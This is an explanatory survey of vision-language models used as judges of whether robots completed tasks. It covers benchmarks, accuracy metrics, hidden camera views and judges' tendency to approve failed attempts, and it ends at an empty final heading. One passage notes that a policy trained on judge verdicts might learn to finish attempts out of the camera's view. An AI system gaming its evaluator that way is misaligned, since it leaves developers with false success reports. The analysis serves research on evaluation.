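# Vision-language models as judges of physical task completion: hidden evidence and changed conditions

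## How a vision-language model judges whether a task is done

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Robotics researchers increasingly use VLMs as judges. They give the model a recording of a robot's attempt and the instruction the robot was following, and ask whether the robot completed the task. They do this mainly to save labour. A single robot-learning experiment produces hundreds or thousands of attempts, according to *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), and paying people to watch them all is expensive. The older way to automate the judging is for an engineer to write a success condition by hand for each task. If the task is to put a bowl on a plate, the condition might check the distance between the two objects and whether the gripper is open. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model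 Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that the approach scales badly, because every new task needs its own formula. With a VLM judge, the engineer only has to write a new sentence describing the task.

### One attempt, from instruction to verdict

When a robot is told to "put the apple in the bowl", a policy, the program that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements, attempts the task. One or more cameras film the attempt, typically at about 30 frames a second. Software then thins out the recording. Navasardyan and colleagues sent whole clips to the models that accept video and 32 evenly spaced stills to the others. Liang and colleagues sent general-purpose models one frame per second, a median of 15 images per video and at most 110. The software puts the instruction and the images into a fixed prompt, the model writes its answer, and a parser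 extracts the verdict. Thinning can remove the frames that show the outcome. At one frame per second, an apple that bounces off the rim may appear above the bowl in one image and be gone from the next.

The task state is the set of task conditions that actually hold at a given moment, the recording is what the cameras captured of that state, and the verdict is the judge's answer. In one episode from REFLECT, a set of scripted kitchen tasks on a real robot arm, the relevant condition is whether the apple is in the bowl. The apple drops from the gripper about 63 seconds in and never reaches the bowl. The recording clearly matches the task state, since the bowl is empty in every later frame. Navasardyan and colleagues report that the judge, Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, still gave the wrong verdict, "success".

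If the only camera is so low that the rim hides the inside of the bowl, the images are consistent with the apple being either in the bowl or behind it, even though the task state is the same as before. This is called partial observability, which means that the recording does not determine the task state. No camera provides a decisive view, meaning one that shows whether the task was done. A judge that answers "failure" is right by luck, but a test that only compares verdicts with outcomes still counts that answer as correct.

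### Success detection as a visual question

Some early systems measured how well an image matched a text description and used the match as a reward. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) instead had a model answer yes-or-no questions about an image or clip, such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?" They called this form of visual question answering SuccessVQA. They tried it on a simulated household, on a real robot arm that inserted and removed gears, and on first-person videos of people doing chores.

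To build the household training data, human raters watched each recording and marked whether the task succeeded and at which frame. A majority vote settled disagreements about success, and the median of the marked frames set the time of success. Du and colleagues then cut the recordings into 211-frame clips and kept one frame per second, which gave eight images for each question. The answer was "yes" if the task was done when the clip ended. They used these examples to fine-tune the vision layers of Flamingo, a DeepMind VLM with three billion parameters, and left its language layers unchanged.

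Du and colleagues combined the clip answers into one verdict on the whole episode, using different rules for different tasks. For the gears, where success depends on the final arrangement of objects, an episode counted as a success if the model answered "no" on the opening clip and "yes" on the closing one. In the simulated household, where success could consist of a behaviour, a "yes" on any clip was enough. If the robot puts the apple in the bowl and later knocks the bowl over, the same clip answers count as a failure under the gear rule and a success under the household rule.

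In 2023, a VLM needed fine-tuning as well as a good question. Without fine-tuning, Flamingo performed close to chance in the simulated household. On the first-person videos, it scored 50% without fine-tuning, 52% with four worked examples in the prompt, and 62% with fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model also lost less accuracy than purpose-built detectors when Du and colleagues moved the camera in the gear tasks. By 2026, researchers routinely put the same question to general-purpose models, which are VLMs not trained specifically to judge robot tasks. There are also specialist judges, fine-tuned to detect robot success or failure or to score progress.

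### What form the answer takes

The output can take forms other than yes or no. Liang and colleagues sorted 114 methods by the question each output answers, and found labels, probabilities, grades, percentages, preferences between two attempts and estimates of the time remaining.

Some models, such as TypeSafe AI's Jev 1.14, assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers and write no text. TOPReward instead uses the probability that an ordinary VLM will produce the token that affirms that the task is complete. RoboReward grades the finished episode from 1 to 5. Liang and colleagues convert such grades to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, so a 4 becomes 0.75. For Flora-Rewarder, which also grades from 1 to 5, they first average the grades, weighted by their probabilities, so equal chances of a 4 and a 5 give 4.5, which becomes 0.875. A progress score estimates how far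 the task has come at each moment of the attempt. ProcVLM, for instance, first writes out the remaining actions and then gives a percentage.

The same number can mean different things in these formats. If it is a well-calibrated probability, 0.75 means that three in four such attempts are complete. If it measures progress, 0.75 means that the apple is most of the way there and the task is not done. Anyone who sets an acceptance threshold has to know which kind of score the judge returns.

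A judge that abstains reports that the evidence is insufficient. A low score can't convey this, because it means that little or nothing has been achieved. Few judges can abstain. ProgressLM can answer "unanswerable", but Liang and colleagues point out that this answer flags a mismatch with a reference demonstration, not a missing camera view.

### What developers do with the verdict

Verdicts have four common uses. As a training reward, the verdict determines which behaviour a reinforcement-learning algorithm strengthens. As a data filter, it determines which attempts enter the next policy's training set. In policy evaluation, developers rank policies by their number of successes. As a retry trigger, a verdict of "failure" makes the robot try again. The consequences of an error differ between these uses, and so do the requirements for the judge. A filter can work with a judge that only ranks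 attempts in the right order, while a retry depends on the verdict for the current attempt.

In all four, according to Navasardyan and colleagues, developers treat the verdict as ground truth and rarely evaluate the judge at length beforehand. AutoEval, a system for testing robot policies automatically, correlated its whole pipeline with human evaluation but did not isolate the success classifier. WorldGym did measure its judge, GPT-4o, which reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 against labels for RT-1, a robot policy. It then applied the judge to different material, rollouts that a world model had generated.

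The model card for Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model for reasoning about robot tasks, lists success detection among the model's specialties, as Liang and colleagues note in their survey. That listing doesn't show how often the model is wrong, and the model was not among the judges tested on FailBench or on Liang and colleagues' own test set.

### Counting the errors

A judge can make two kinds of error. A false success is a failed attempt that the judge labels a success, and a missed success is a successful attempt that it labels a failure. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts, of which 60 succeed and 40 fail. If the judge labels 54 of the successes and 12 of the failures as successes, there are 6 missed successes and 12 false successes.

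Plain accuracy is 82 out of 100. Balanced accuracy takes the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly, and averages the two:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (54/60 + 28/40) = ½ × (0.90 + 0.70) = 0.80

A judge that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.50, whatever the mix of successes and failures. Plain accuracy has no such fixed baseline, which undermines at least one published result. RoboFAC-7B, a specialist judge, had a reported accuracy of 80.6% on its developers' own real-robot recordings, which comprised 960 failures and 244 successes. Answering "failure" every time would have scored 79.7%. When Navasardyan and colleagues tested the model on 30 failures and 30 successes from the same collection, it identified every failure but only 2 of the successes, a balanced accuracy of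 ½ × (30/30 + 2/30) = 0.53. Applied to the original mix, those two rates give a plain accuracy of 81.1%, within half a percentage point of the published figure. That figure is therefore reproducible, but it provides almost no evidence of whether the model can tell success from failure.

Balanced accuracy does not show which type of error is more common. A judge that wrongly rejects 18 of the 60 successes and wrongly accepts only 4 of the 40 failures also scores 0.80.

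Judging progress during an attempt requires other measures, and how the judge is asked also matters. Suppose four images, taken one second apart, show the apple on the table, in the gripper, above the bowl and on the floor. In a sequence query, the judge receives all four in order and gives each a completion score. Scores of 0, 40, 70 and 10 imply two rises and then a fall. In a pair query, the judge receives two neighbouring images, labelled BEFORE and AFTER, and decides only whether the later one is closer to the goal. The four images require three such queries, and the correct answers are +1, +1 and −1.

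The pair query that Liang and colleagues use has no option for "unchanged" or "cannot tell". A sequence query can return equal scores. If the judge had answered 0, 40, 70 and 70, it would have missed the fall. The prompts for both kinds of query warn against treating elapsed time as evidence of progress, and the sequence prompt adds that scores need not keep increasing or end at 100. A pair query never establishes whether the task is finished, but the last score in a sequence is close to a verdict on that.

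Liang and colleagues score these rises and falls with Macro-F1, the average of the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls. For each class, F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the judge's calls that are correct and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. In an example with 90 rises and 10 falls, a judge labels 10 steps as falls, 4 of them correctly, and the other 90 as rises. Its precision and recall on falls are both 0.40, so its F1 there is 0.40. On rises both are 84/90, so its F1 is 0.93. Its Macro-F1 is therefore 0.67.

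A program that ignores the images and always answers "rising" is correct on 90 of these steps, while the judge is correct on 88. The program's F1 is 0.95 on rises but zero on falls, which gives a Macro-F1 of 0.47. These proportions are realistic. Of the 17,381 steps that Liang and colleagues score, 1,702 are falls, and always answering "rising" gives a Macro-F1 of 0.474. That score is the right baseline for a judge's Macro-F1, rather than 0.50, which is chance level for balanced accuracy.

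### The two test sets

FailBench, published in September 2026, tests whether a model can judge if a robot's attempt at a task succeeded or failed. It contains 2,197 attempts (1,176 failures and 1,021 successes), each with an instruction, a visual record and a binary label. Navasardyan and colleagues drew them from 14 public sources, 12 from real robots and 2 from simulation. Each source is an independently collected set of recordings with its own robots, cameras, tasks and labelling rule. They screened about 30 candidates and required that a source record a robot carrying out a task, supply its own outcome label, and add a task family, robot or type of failure that the set still lacked. Each source contributes between 30 and 300 attempts. Eight sources provide a single camera view, and five include a wrist camera. Two provide only frames from the start and the end.

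Most of the failures were unstaged and happened during policy runs or while a person was steering the arm. Others were deliberate mistakes by a person or were scripted, and researchers created some by altering a successful recording or deriving a negative label from a quality score. Navasardyan and colleagues report that 75% of the failures were unstaged, but their counts by source suggest that this figure is a share of attempts. Sources with unstaged failures supply 1,643 of the 2,197 attempts (75%) but 848 of the 1,176 failures (72%). One further source has 60 failures of undocumented origin.

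The labels come from the original collectors, so the meaning of "failure" varies somewhat between sources. In RH20T, a large collection of recordings of robots steered by people, the operator rated each attempt from 0 to 9, and only 0 and 1 count as failures. In BotFails, a single anomalous frame makes the whole episode a failure, even if the robot recovers. In the simulated sources, a programmed condition determines the label. Some disagreement is probably unavoidable. Du and colleagues put human-level balanced accuracy at only about 88% in their simulated household, because raters disagreed with one another.

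Navasardyan and colleagues inspected roughly a quarter of FailBench by hand and replaced any attempt whose label they found wrong or ambiguous. They also left out the middle grades from several sources, such as "suboptimal" or "partial progress". These choices make the binary test fair, but a judge used in a laboratory will also have to assess near-completions. FailBench also has no label for whether the recording shows the outcome, so readers cannot tell from the score alone whether wrong verdicts come from a poor judge or a poor camera angle.

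RRM-Bench-1K, which Liang and colleagues published in November 2026, includes that missing label. Its 1,117 videos cover 52 tasks and five robots, and come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs learned policies on real robots. Every failure arose while a policy was running. Several videos can show the same attempt, because up to three cameras filmed each attempt and some videos pair a recording with a narrower instruction. Liang and colleagues' counts imply fewer than 220 separate attempts, all from one platform, so the set has much less variety than FailBench.

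For each task, annotators wrote down the conditions that earn credit and the rule for whether that credit lasts. A placement that must persist loses its credit if the robot undoes it, while a required action keeps its credit after the robot moves on. Models then proposed moments when something changed, annotators checked these against the video and marked what the models had missed, and a program compiled the result into a task-state score over time. A separate label records whether each camera view gives sufficient evidence (715 videos), partial evidence (374) or insufficient evidence (28) to judge the task. If the apple lands in the bowl outside the wrist camera's view, the task state still counts it as placed, and only that camera's label changes.

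Four contrast suites cover situations in which the usual signs of success may not match the actual outcome. In the apple example, the gripper closes on nothing but still makes the placing motion (Action–Effect), the apple goes into the wrong bowl (Semantic/Ordered Constraint), it goes into the right bowl and is then tipped out (Persistence/Reversal), or it goes in where the camera cannot see it (Visibility). The Visibility suite mostly pairs a reduced view with a sufficient view of the same execution, so the task state stays fixed and only the evidence varies.

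The two panels of judges barely overlap.

| Kind of judge | FailBench (13) | RRM-Bench-1K (27) |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma-4-31B-it, GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-Thinking in three sizes | GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Models trained for robot work but not for judging | Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, HY-Embodied-0.5 | none |
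| Specialist judges | Guardian, RoboReward-8B, ViFailback-8B, RoboFAC-7B, FailSense-Calvin-3B | 19 judges from 14 methods, among them Robometer, RoboReward-4B, Robo-Dopamine, VLAC-Cut and Flora-Rewarder |
| Model that returns only probabilities | none | Jev 1.14 |

FailBench does not include the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 3 Flash from 2025, so the FailBench scores are weak evidence of what the best current model can do. RRM-Bench-1K includes GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but Liang and colleagues ran Sol at low reasoning effort and Opus at medium, and more effort might change their results. Scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable, because no version of any judge was tested on both and the headline metrics measure different things.

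## When a recording cannot settle the outcome

Even a judge that reads every image perfectly will make some errors, because some recordings are compatible with both success and failure. The number of unavoidable errors can be calculated from how often such recordings occur and how often the attempts succeed.

### The limit no judge can beat

Let s be the task state, either success or failure, and let o be the recording as it reaches the judge, after any thinning and resizing. Of all the attempts that would produce exactly o, some share p succeeded. A judge that answers "success" on o is right with probability p, and one that answers "failure" is right with probability 1 − p. Mixing the two answers at random only gives an average of those figures. So:

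best possible accuracy on o = max[P(success given o), P(failure given o)]

The average of this quantity over all recordings, weighted by how often each occurs, is the highest accuracy any judge can reach. In the example of the low camera and the bowl, the images look the same whether the apple is in the bowl or behind it. If the policy gets the apple into the bowl in 60% of such attempts, the best answer is "success", which is right 60% of the time. A larger model or a longer chain of reasoning cannot improve on that, because the judge would still have only the same o.

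Suppose half of all attempts succeed, something blocks the view in 30% of them regardless of the outcome, and the judge is 95% accurate on clear views, for successes and failures alike. On blocked views it is right half the time, whatever it answers:

overall accuracy = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815

In 1,000 attempts, the judge makes 185 errors, 150 of them on blocked views. A perfect model would remove only the other 35, raising accuracy to 0.85.

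If the judge leaves the 300 blocked attempts unanswered, it makes 35 errors in 700 verdicts, an accuracy of 0.95. Someone still has to inspect, repeat or discard the other 300. An accuracy figure for a judge that abstains therefore means little without the share of attempts it answered, which is 70% here.

Now suppose that 80% of attempts succeed and the judge labels every attempt a success when the view is blocked. Accuracy rises to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.905, although its view is no better than before. In 1,000 attempts, all 60 hidden failures and 7 of the 140 visible ones become false successes, about a third of all failures. Balanced accuracy is still 0.815, because the judge labels 96.5% of successes correctly but only 66.5% of failures.

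### When failures are harder to see than successes

Blocking is harder to handle when it depends on the outcome. For example, a failed grasp might often send the apple rolling out of the frame. If half of all attempts succeed, as before, and the view is blocked in 50% of failures but only 10% of successes, it is still blocked in 30% of attempts overall. A blocked view is now evidence of failure, since 250 of the 300 blocked attempts are failures. A judge that answers "failure" on every blocked attempt has an overall accuracy of 0.915.

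That rule can fail when the policy changes. A new policy might succeed just as often but often leave the gripper over the bowl after a success, so that the view is blocked in 50% of successes and 10% of failures. The same rule is then right on only 50 of the 300 blocked attempts, and overall accuracy falls to 0.715. A policy trained on the judge's verdicts might also learn to finish its attempts where the camera can't see.

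Abstaining doesn't solve this problem either. In the rolling-apple case, the clear views contain 450 successes and 250 failures, which suggests a success rate of 64% when the true rate is 50%. Even with a perfect judge for the clear views, a developer knows only that the true rate is between 45% (if every blocked attempt failed) and 75% (if every one succeeded). An independent check on the blocked attempts could narrow that range, but more recordings from the same camera will not.

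The evaluation in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) has the same gap. The paper presents a specialist judge that returns a probability of success, and tests it partly on 200 clips from public robot datasets. One person labelled the clips and found 65 ambiguous. The judge was correct on 126 of the other 135 (93.3%), and Chen declines to extend that figure to the full set. Depending on the true outcomes of the 65, its accuracy on all 200 could be anywhere from 63% to 95.5%.

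### How evidence goes missing

The most familiar cause is occlusion, where something blocks the camera's view of the outcome. When a gripper pushes a peg into a hole, its fingers can hide the rim. A cereal box can hide the plate behind it, and a closed drawer hides whatever the robot put inside.

Evidence can also be out of frame. A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so the object may leave the picture when the gripper releases it and pulls away. In one successful RRM-Bench-1K execution, the placement happens outside the wrist camera's view, but the front camera shows it. The recording can also stop too early, which Chen lists among RoboJev's limitations. If a clip ends as the gripper releases a cup at the edge of a shelf, it doesn't show whether the cup stayed there.

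Some events fall between the sampled frames. RoboJev receives ten frames from the main camera, evenly spaced from the start of the attempt to the end. In a one-minute attempt, the frames are 6.7 seconds apart, so an event lasting 0.2 seconds has about a 3% chance of being captured. At one frame per second, the chance is 20%. Missing the event matters most when it leaves no trace. If the instruction is to tap a bell once, the bell looks the same after no taps, one tap or two.

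Even for ordinary tasks, the final frames are often not enough to judge the outcome. Chen used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, to measure how well RoboJev ranks attempts. On 459 attempts from labs and robots that were not in its robot-specific training, AUROC was 0.890 with the usual frames and 0.776 with only the final frame from each camera.

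The detail that decides the outcome may be too small to see in the image. In a shot framed to show the whole workspace, the evidence of whether a peg is fully seated may occupy what Navasardyan and colleagues describe as "a few dozen pixels". Shrinking the image makes the detail even harder to see. Liang and colleagues shrank the frames they sent to Jev 1.14 to fit within 280 by 280 pixels. If a frame that wide spans one metre of table, each pixel covers about 3.6 mm, so a peg that stops 2 mm short is off by roughly half a pixel. In an original image 1,920 pixels wide, the same gap would be about four pixels.

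Cameras do not record some properties, such as how tightly a robot has screwed on a lid, how hard it is pressing a sponge against a pan, or how hot the soup is, although steam may be a clue. Four of FailBench's sources include force-torque or audio recordings, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the judges only images and instructions.

Other sensors do not always provide more evidence than a camera. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, compared the two in simulation, with a two-armed robot that passed a cube between its arms or inserted a peg. Bedi varied the objects' positions and friction so that some attempts failed naturally, kept only attempts that passed a crude check on the robot's joint data, 500 per task, and trained detectors to find the false successes among them. The true outcomes came from simulator data hidden from the detectors.

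| Task | False successes found from joint velocities | False successes found from the final image |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting the peg | 65% | 94% |

The image detector used only the object's position and its area in pixels. Adding force readings to the joint data made no measurable difference. Bedi points out that the joint-velocity results are probably too high for a real robot, because they depend on differences of about one part in a thousand that normal sensor noise would hide. The study also used a single random seed and a scripted controller that had access to the peg's position.

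These detection rates show only the minimum share of failures that each kind of data could reveal. The image detector caught 94% of failures, so the final images contained enough evidence to catch at least that many. The joint-data detector caught 65%, but a better detector might have found evidence of the rest in the same data.

### Telling missing evidence from unused evidence

A judge can also fail when the evidence is in the images it received. In one FailBench attempt, one camera makes it look as if the gripper is holding a bunch of grapes, while two others show the grapes lying on the table. The judge had all three views and still answered "success". The limit on accuracy does not explain that error, and another camera would not necessarily have prevented it.

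Human reviewers can help separate the two problems. One group sees what the judge saw, with the same frames, resolution and instruction, and is not told the outcome. Another group then sees the full recordings from every camera. The groups must not overlap, because anyone who has seen the full recordings already knows what to look for in the judge's images.

| People with the judge's images | People with all the cameras | Likely cause of the judge's error |
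|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The judge did not use evidence it had |
| Cannot tell, or wrong | Right | The evidence existed but did not reach the judge |
| Cannot tell | Cannot tell | No camera captured the outcome, or the rule for success is unclear |

In the middle case, a further check is to show people the footage from the judge's camera at full frame rate and resolution. If they can now tell the outcome, the software discarded the evidence while preparing the judge's input. If they still can't, the camera was in the wrong place.

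Both groups need to be able to answer "cannot tell", or their guesses will be mistaken for knowledge. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) allows this when labelling robot attempts, some of which were generated by learned video simulators. Its annotation prompt includes the answer "unjudgeable" and a note that blur, a limited view or an object out of view does not by itself imply failure. The sample should also include attempts that the judge got right, since some of those verdicts will be lucky guesses made when the view was blocked.

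The "wrong" in the middle row matters because a camera view can be misleading as well as incomplete. Someone who saw only the first camera's view of the grapes might confidently say that the gripper was holding them. If people can settle the outcome from the judge's images, the images contain enough evidence. If people can't, the evidence isn't necessarily missing, because a program might still detect a difference too slight for them to notice.

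Cropping can test, without human help, whether a judge is failing to use evidence already in its images. A crop adds no information, so if cropping reliably improves the verdicts, the judge was either overlooking evidence or losing it when resizing the images. When Navasardyan and colleagues cropped FailBench's images to the region that decides the outcome, Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points, so at least a small part of its error was avoidable with the existing cameras.

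### How often a single view falls short

According to Liang and colleagues' evidence labels, 402 of the 1,117 videos in RRM-Bench-1K (36%) do not show enough to judge the task, although only 22 show no evidence of it at all.

Most of these gaps come from the choice of camera. For 347 of the 402 videos, another camera recorded enough of the same execution to judge it. When Liang and colleagues could not establish an effect from any view, they left it unresolved and excluded it from their task-state scores.

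That 36% can't simply replace the 30% in the worked example, because a partial view often makes one outcome more likely than the other. It may show two of three objects in place, or show the apple approaching the bowl without showing where it lands. The figure also isn't an estimate for robot laboratories in general, since the videos come from a single platform and the annotators chose executions partly to fill the contrast suites.

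In Chen's more varied collection, which has one clip from each public dataset, 65 of 200 clips (32.5%) are ambiguous. This share is similar to RRM-Bench-1K's, but the two figures count different things. Chen's relies on one person's judgement and may include clips where the view is clear but the instruction is vague. Still, both figures suggest that missing evidence is too common for developers to treat as an exception.

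### Hiding objects under controlled conditions

The effect of a blocked view is hard to isolate in natural recordings, because the task, the robot and the camera tend to vary with it. In simulation, an experimenter can change what is visible and keep everything else the same. *LIBERO-Occ* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks.

The program reads a task's formal specification to find the objects and destinations that matter. It then places an extra object on the line between the main camera and one of these targets, avoiding objects that could be confused with those in the task. It renders the scene with and without the extra object to check that the object hides enough of the target without hiding almost all of it. It rejects any placement that causes a collision. Finally, it replays the original demonstration and keeps the scene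 only if the robot can still complete the task.

Li and colleagues measure severity as the share of the target's visible area that is lost:

severity = (full area − visible area) ÷ full area

A bowl that fills 1,200 pixels in the original scene and 300 in the altered one has a severity of 0.75. Of the 2,000 resulting tasks, 900 hide only the object to be moved, 750 hide only its destination, and 350 hide both. The labels "light", "medium" and "heavy" refer to the bottom quarter, middle half and top quarter of severity within each of LIBERO's four task suites, so the threshold for "heavy" can differ between suites.

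LIBERO-Occ tests robot policies, not judges. With only the main camera, five existing policies succeeded in 88% to 96% of attempts on the original tasks and 41% to 57% on the occluded ones. Giving policies a real second view added 2.2 to 8.3 percentage points on the original tasks and 22.1 to 45.5 on the occluded ones. These results show how much the policies depended on the missing evidence, but not how much a judge would. If the task is to put an apple in a bowl, a policy has to find the bowl before it can act. A judge has to see whether the apple is in the bowl afterwards, which may be visible even when the bowl is half hidden. A version for judges would need to hide the final state in both successful and failed attempts, while the simulator recorded the true outcome.

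Li and colleagues also trained a policy to generate the missing second view from the occluded image. The policy succeeded in 65% of attempts on the occluded tasks, compared with 57% for the best existing policy and 74% for the same system with the real view. A judge could use generated views too, and they might help it interpret what the camera captured. But they can't raise the limit on its accuracy, because the generating model computes them from the same recording. If the rim hides the inside of the bowl, a model trained mostly on successful attempts may well draw an apple there, whether or not the robot put one in.

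## What judges answer when the decisive view is hidden

Liang and colleagues tested how judges respond when a camera misses the outcome. They used the 347 reduced views in RRM-Bench-1K that have a sufficient view of the same execution, and scored each judge on both recordings in each pair, using the same one-second steps and task-state labels.

### The same execution from two cameras

The test covered 26 of the 27 judges, leaving out Robo-ValueRL because it needs several views at once. The general-purpose models answered sequence queries, giving every sampled image a completion score. Macro-F1, which measures how well a judge identifies rises and falls in progress, was lower on the reduced view for 24 of the 26 judges. It dropped by at least 0.04 for 15 judges, and the largest drop was 0.129.

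| Judge | Macro-F1, sufficient view | Macro-F1, reduced view | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 | −0.061 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.588 | 0.561 | −0.027 |
| Robometer | 0.582 | 0.527 | −0.055 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.570 | 0.441 | −0.129 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.560 | 0.531 | −0.029 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 | −0.068 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.551 | 0.511 | −0.040 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.534 | 0.525 | −0.009 |
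| SOLE-R1 | 0.494 | 0.498 | +0.004 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.466 | 0.337 | −0.129 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.389 | 0.294 | −0.095 |
| LRM-8B (Progress) | 0.158 | 0.215 | +0.057 |

The results of the two judges that did not lose accuracy are weak evidence that a judge can be accurate when the outcome is hidden. SOLE-R1's accuracy barely changed, and LRM-8B's was very low on both views. Across the benchmark, LRM-8B leaves its score unchanged on 73% of steps.

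These drops probably understate the effect of hiding an outcome. All but six of the reduced views show part of the evidence, and each evidence label covers a whole video. A wrist camera may show the robot grasping and carrying an apple and miss only the release, so a judge can still get most of the steps right. Accuracy also had little room to fall, because the best score with a sufficient view was only 0.618, and a program that always answers "rising" gets 0.474 on the full benchmark.

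Some of the drop may not come from missing evidence. A wrist camera moves with the gripper and films objects from close up. A judge that learned mostly from fixed cameras might do worse on such footage even if the footage showed everything it needed. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to block part of a single camera's view, as the LIBERO-Occ experiments did for robot policies.

Macro-F1 also fails to distinguish between two different reactions. When the apple leaves the picture, one judge might keep its last score, while another might report that the robot has lost the apple. Keeping the last score is more sensible, but Liang and colleagues count an unchanged score as a miss whether the correct answer is a rise or a fall. A judge that kept its score constant for a whole video would get a Macro-F1 of zero, well below the program that always answers "rising".

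None of the judges could report that the evidence was insufficient. In the pair prompt, Liang and colleagues tell the models to pick the better-supported direction even if the images are ambiguous. In the sequence prompt, they require one number for every image. The specialist judges return a score for whatever they receive. If a model had replied that it couldn't see the bowl, the parser would have found no valid answer, and those steps would have dropped out of the score instead of counting as an abstention. Because the test forced the judges to answer, it doesn't show that a model allowed to abstain would fail to do so.

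### Views that show nothing of the task

Liang and colleagues excluded the 22 videos that show no evidence of the task from that comparison and analysed them separately. These videos cover 194 steps, 182 rises and 12 falls. In pair queries, where the judge is given two neighbouring images and must say whether the second is closer to the goal, six of the seven general-purpose models answered "closer" on 55% to 99% of these steps. Jev 1.14 did so on 96%. Three specialist judges that produce scores over time, Flora-Rewarder, VLAC-Cut and SOLE-R1, reported a rise on 60% to 66%.

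"Closer" is the best guess here because 94% of the steps are rises, but it is only a guess. The six models had a Macro-F1 between 0.41 and 0.53, and Jev had 0.473. Always answering "closer" would have scored 0.484, and with only 12 falls in the set, a few lucky answers could account for the scores above that. Answering "closer" less often would not be a sign of caution either, since the only other answer is that the robot has moved further from the goal.

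In sequence queries, the same seven models gave the same videos nearly constant scores, reporting a rise on at most 7.2% of the steps. Nearly constant scores are the most reasonable response for a judge that can't abstain, although the direction test counts them as wrong.

Jev behaved differently, reporting a rise on 59% of the steps, compared with 89% in the videos that showed enough of the same executions. This may be partly because its scores vary almost continuously, so even a tiny change counts as a rise or a fall. Liang and colleagues calculate each score by averaging five completion levels, weighted by Jev's probabilities. Over the whole benchmark, Jev's score stays exactly the same on 4.3% of steps, compared with 16% to 61% for the general-purpose models.

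A constant score can still mislead a developer who treats the final score as a verdict. In one successful execution, the robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes the drawer. The front camera shows every step, but the wrist camera faces the front of the drawer and misses the placement. Claude Opus 5.5 ended at 1.00 on the front view and 0.04 on the wrist view. PRIMO-R1, a specialist judge, ended at 1.00 and 0.33. With an acceptance threshold of 0.5, both would have accepted the execution from the front view and wrongly rejected it from the wrist view. Robo-Dopamine-GRM-2.0, however, ended higher on the wrist view than on the front view.

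### Ambiguous images and verdicts of "success"

Navasardyan and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion with FailBench. They reviewed attempts that the judges got wrong and read the reasoning Gemma-4-31B-it wrote before its verdicts. They found that the model tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous.

The episode with the dropped apple is one of the two main cases. While verifying the outcome in its reasoning, Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl, but the bowl was empty.

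The other case is the attempt where the grapes look held from only one of three cameras. Gemma's output described them as "now inside the gripper jaws", and its reasoning did not reconcile that view with the other two.

In some other traces, a problem comes up but does not change the verdict. When a robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer, Gemma's trace included the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or just at the drawer. The question went unanswered, and the verdict was "success". Gemma's conclusion about a failed stacking attempt was "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." Navasardyan and colleagues interpret this as requiring proof of failure rather than success.

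Navasardyan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a reading of selected examples. They followed no fixed protocol, looked at a small share of the errors, and make no statistical claim. All the traces came from Gemma, so the pattern may not hold for the other 12 judges. A model's written reasoning also may not be what determined its verdict.

Gemma's reasoning traces averaged 1,868 characters when its verdict was wrong and 1,464 when it was right, and the median was also higher for wrong verdicts. This makes it unlikely that Gemma erred because it spent too little reasoning on the harder attempts. Difficult recordings could easily produce both long traces and wrong answers, so the difference doesn't show that longer reasoning causes errors or that more reasoning would fail to help. Testing either possibility would require giving the same model different reasoning budgets for the same recordings.

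All 30 REFLECT episodes in FailBench are failures, so every "success" verdict on them is wrong. Gemini 3 Flash called 18 of them successes, GPT-4o 14 and Gemma 8. These counts changed when Navasardyan and colleagues reran two of the models as the baseline for their cropping experiment, even though they chose settings to make the output more repeatable. Gemini made 13 of these errors and Gemma 11. Because the set contains no successes, the counts can't show whether a judge favours success or is simply inaccurate. Two specialist judges, RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, are clearly biased towards failure, answering "failure" for almost every episode in the benchmark.

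*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that judges tend to approve. It tested models from more than 13 families as judges of software agents working in web browsers and desktop programs, and of a simulated robot that had to fit an L-shaped piece into a base and hang a wrench on it. The judges approved too many flawed attempts, and some recognised only half of the failures. Asking for a plain verdict of success or failure made the problem worse. Extra computation while answering did not remove it, and majority votes over repeated answers helped little because the answers mostly had the same bias.

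Andrade and colleagues reduced the bias by splitting the judgement into two steps. The model first described what a good attempt should look like, based only on the task and the opening image, and then judged the recording against that description. This raised the share of failures it recognised by up to 25 percentage points. The model evidently had useful knowledge about the task that it didn't apply when it judged the attempt directly. But nearly all of the roughly 1,300 tasks were on a computer, only one involved a robot, and the study did not deliberately hide the outcomes. It is therefore better evidence of a general tendency to approve than of what a judge does when a robot's gripper blocks the camera.

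### Why hidden outcomes can lose credit or gain it

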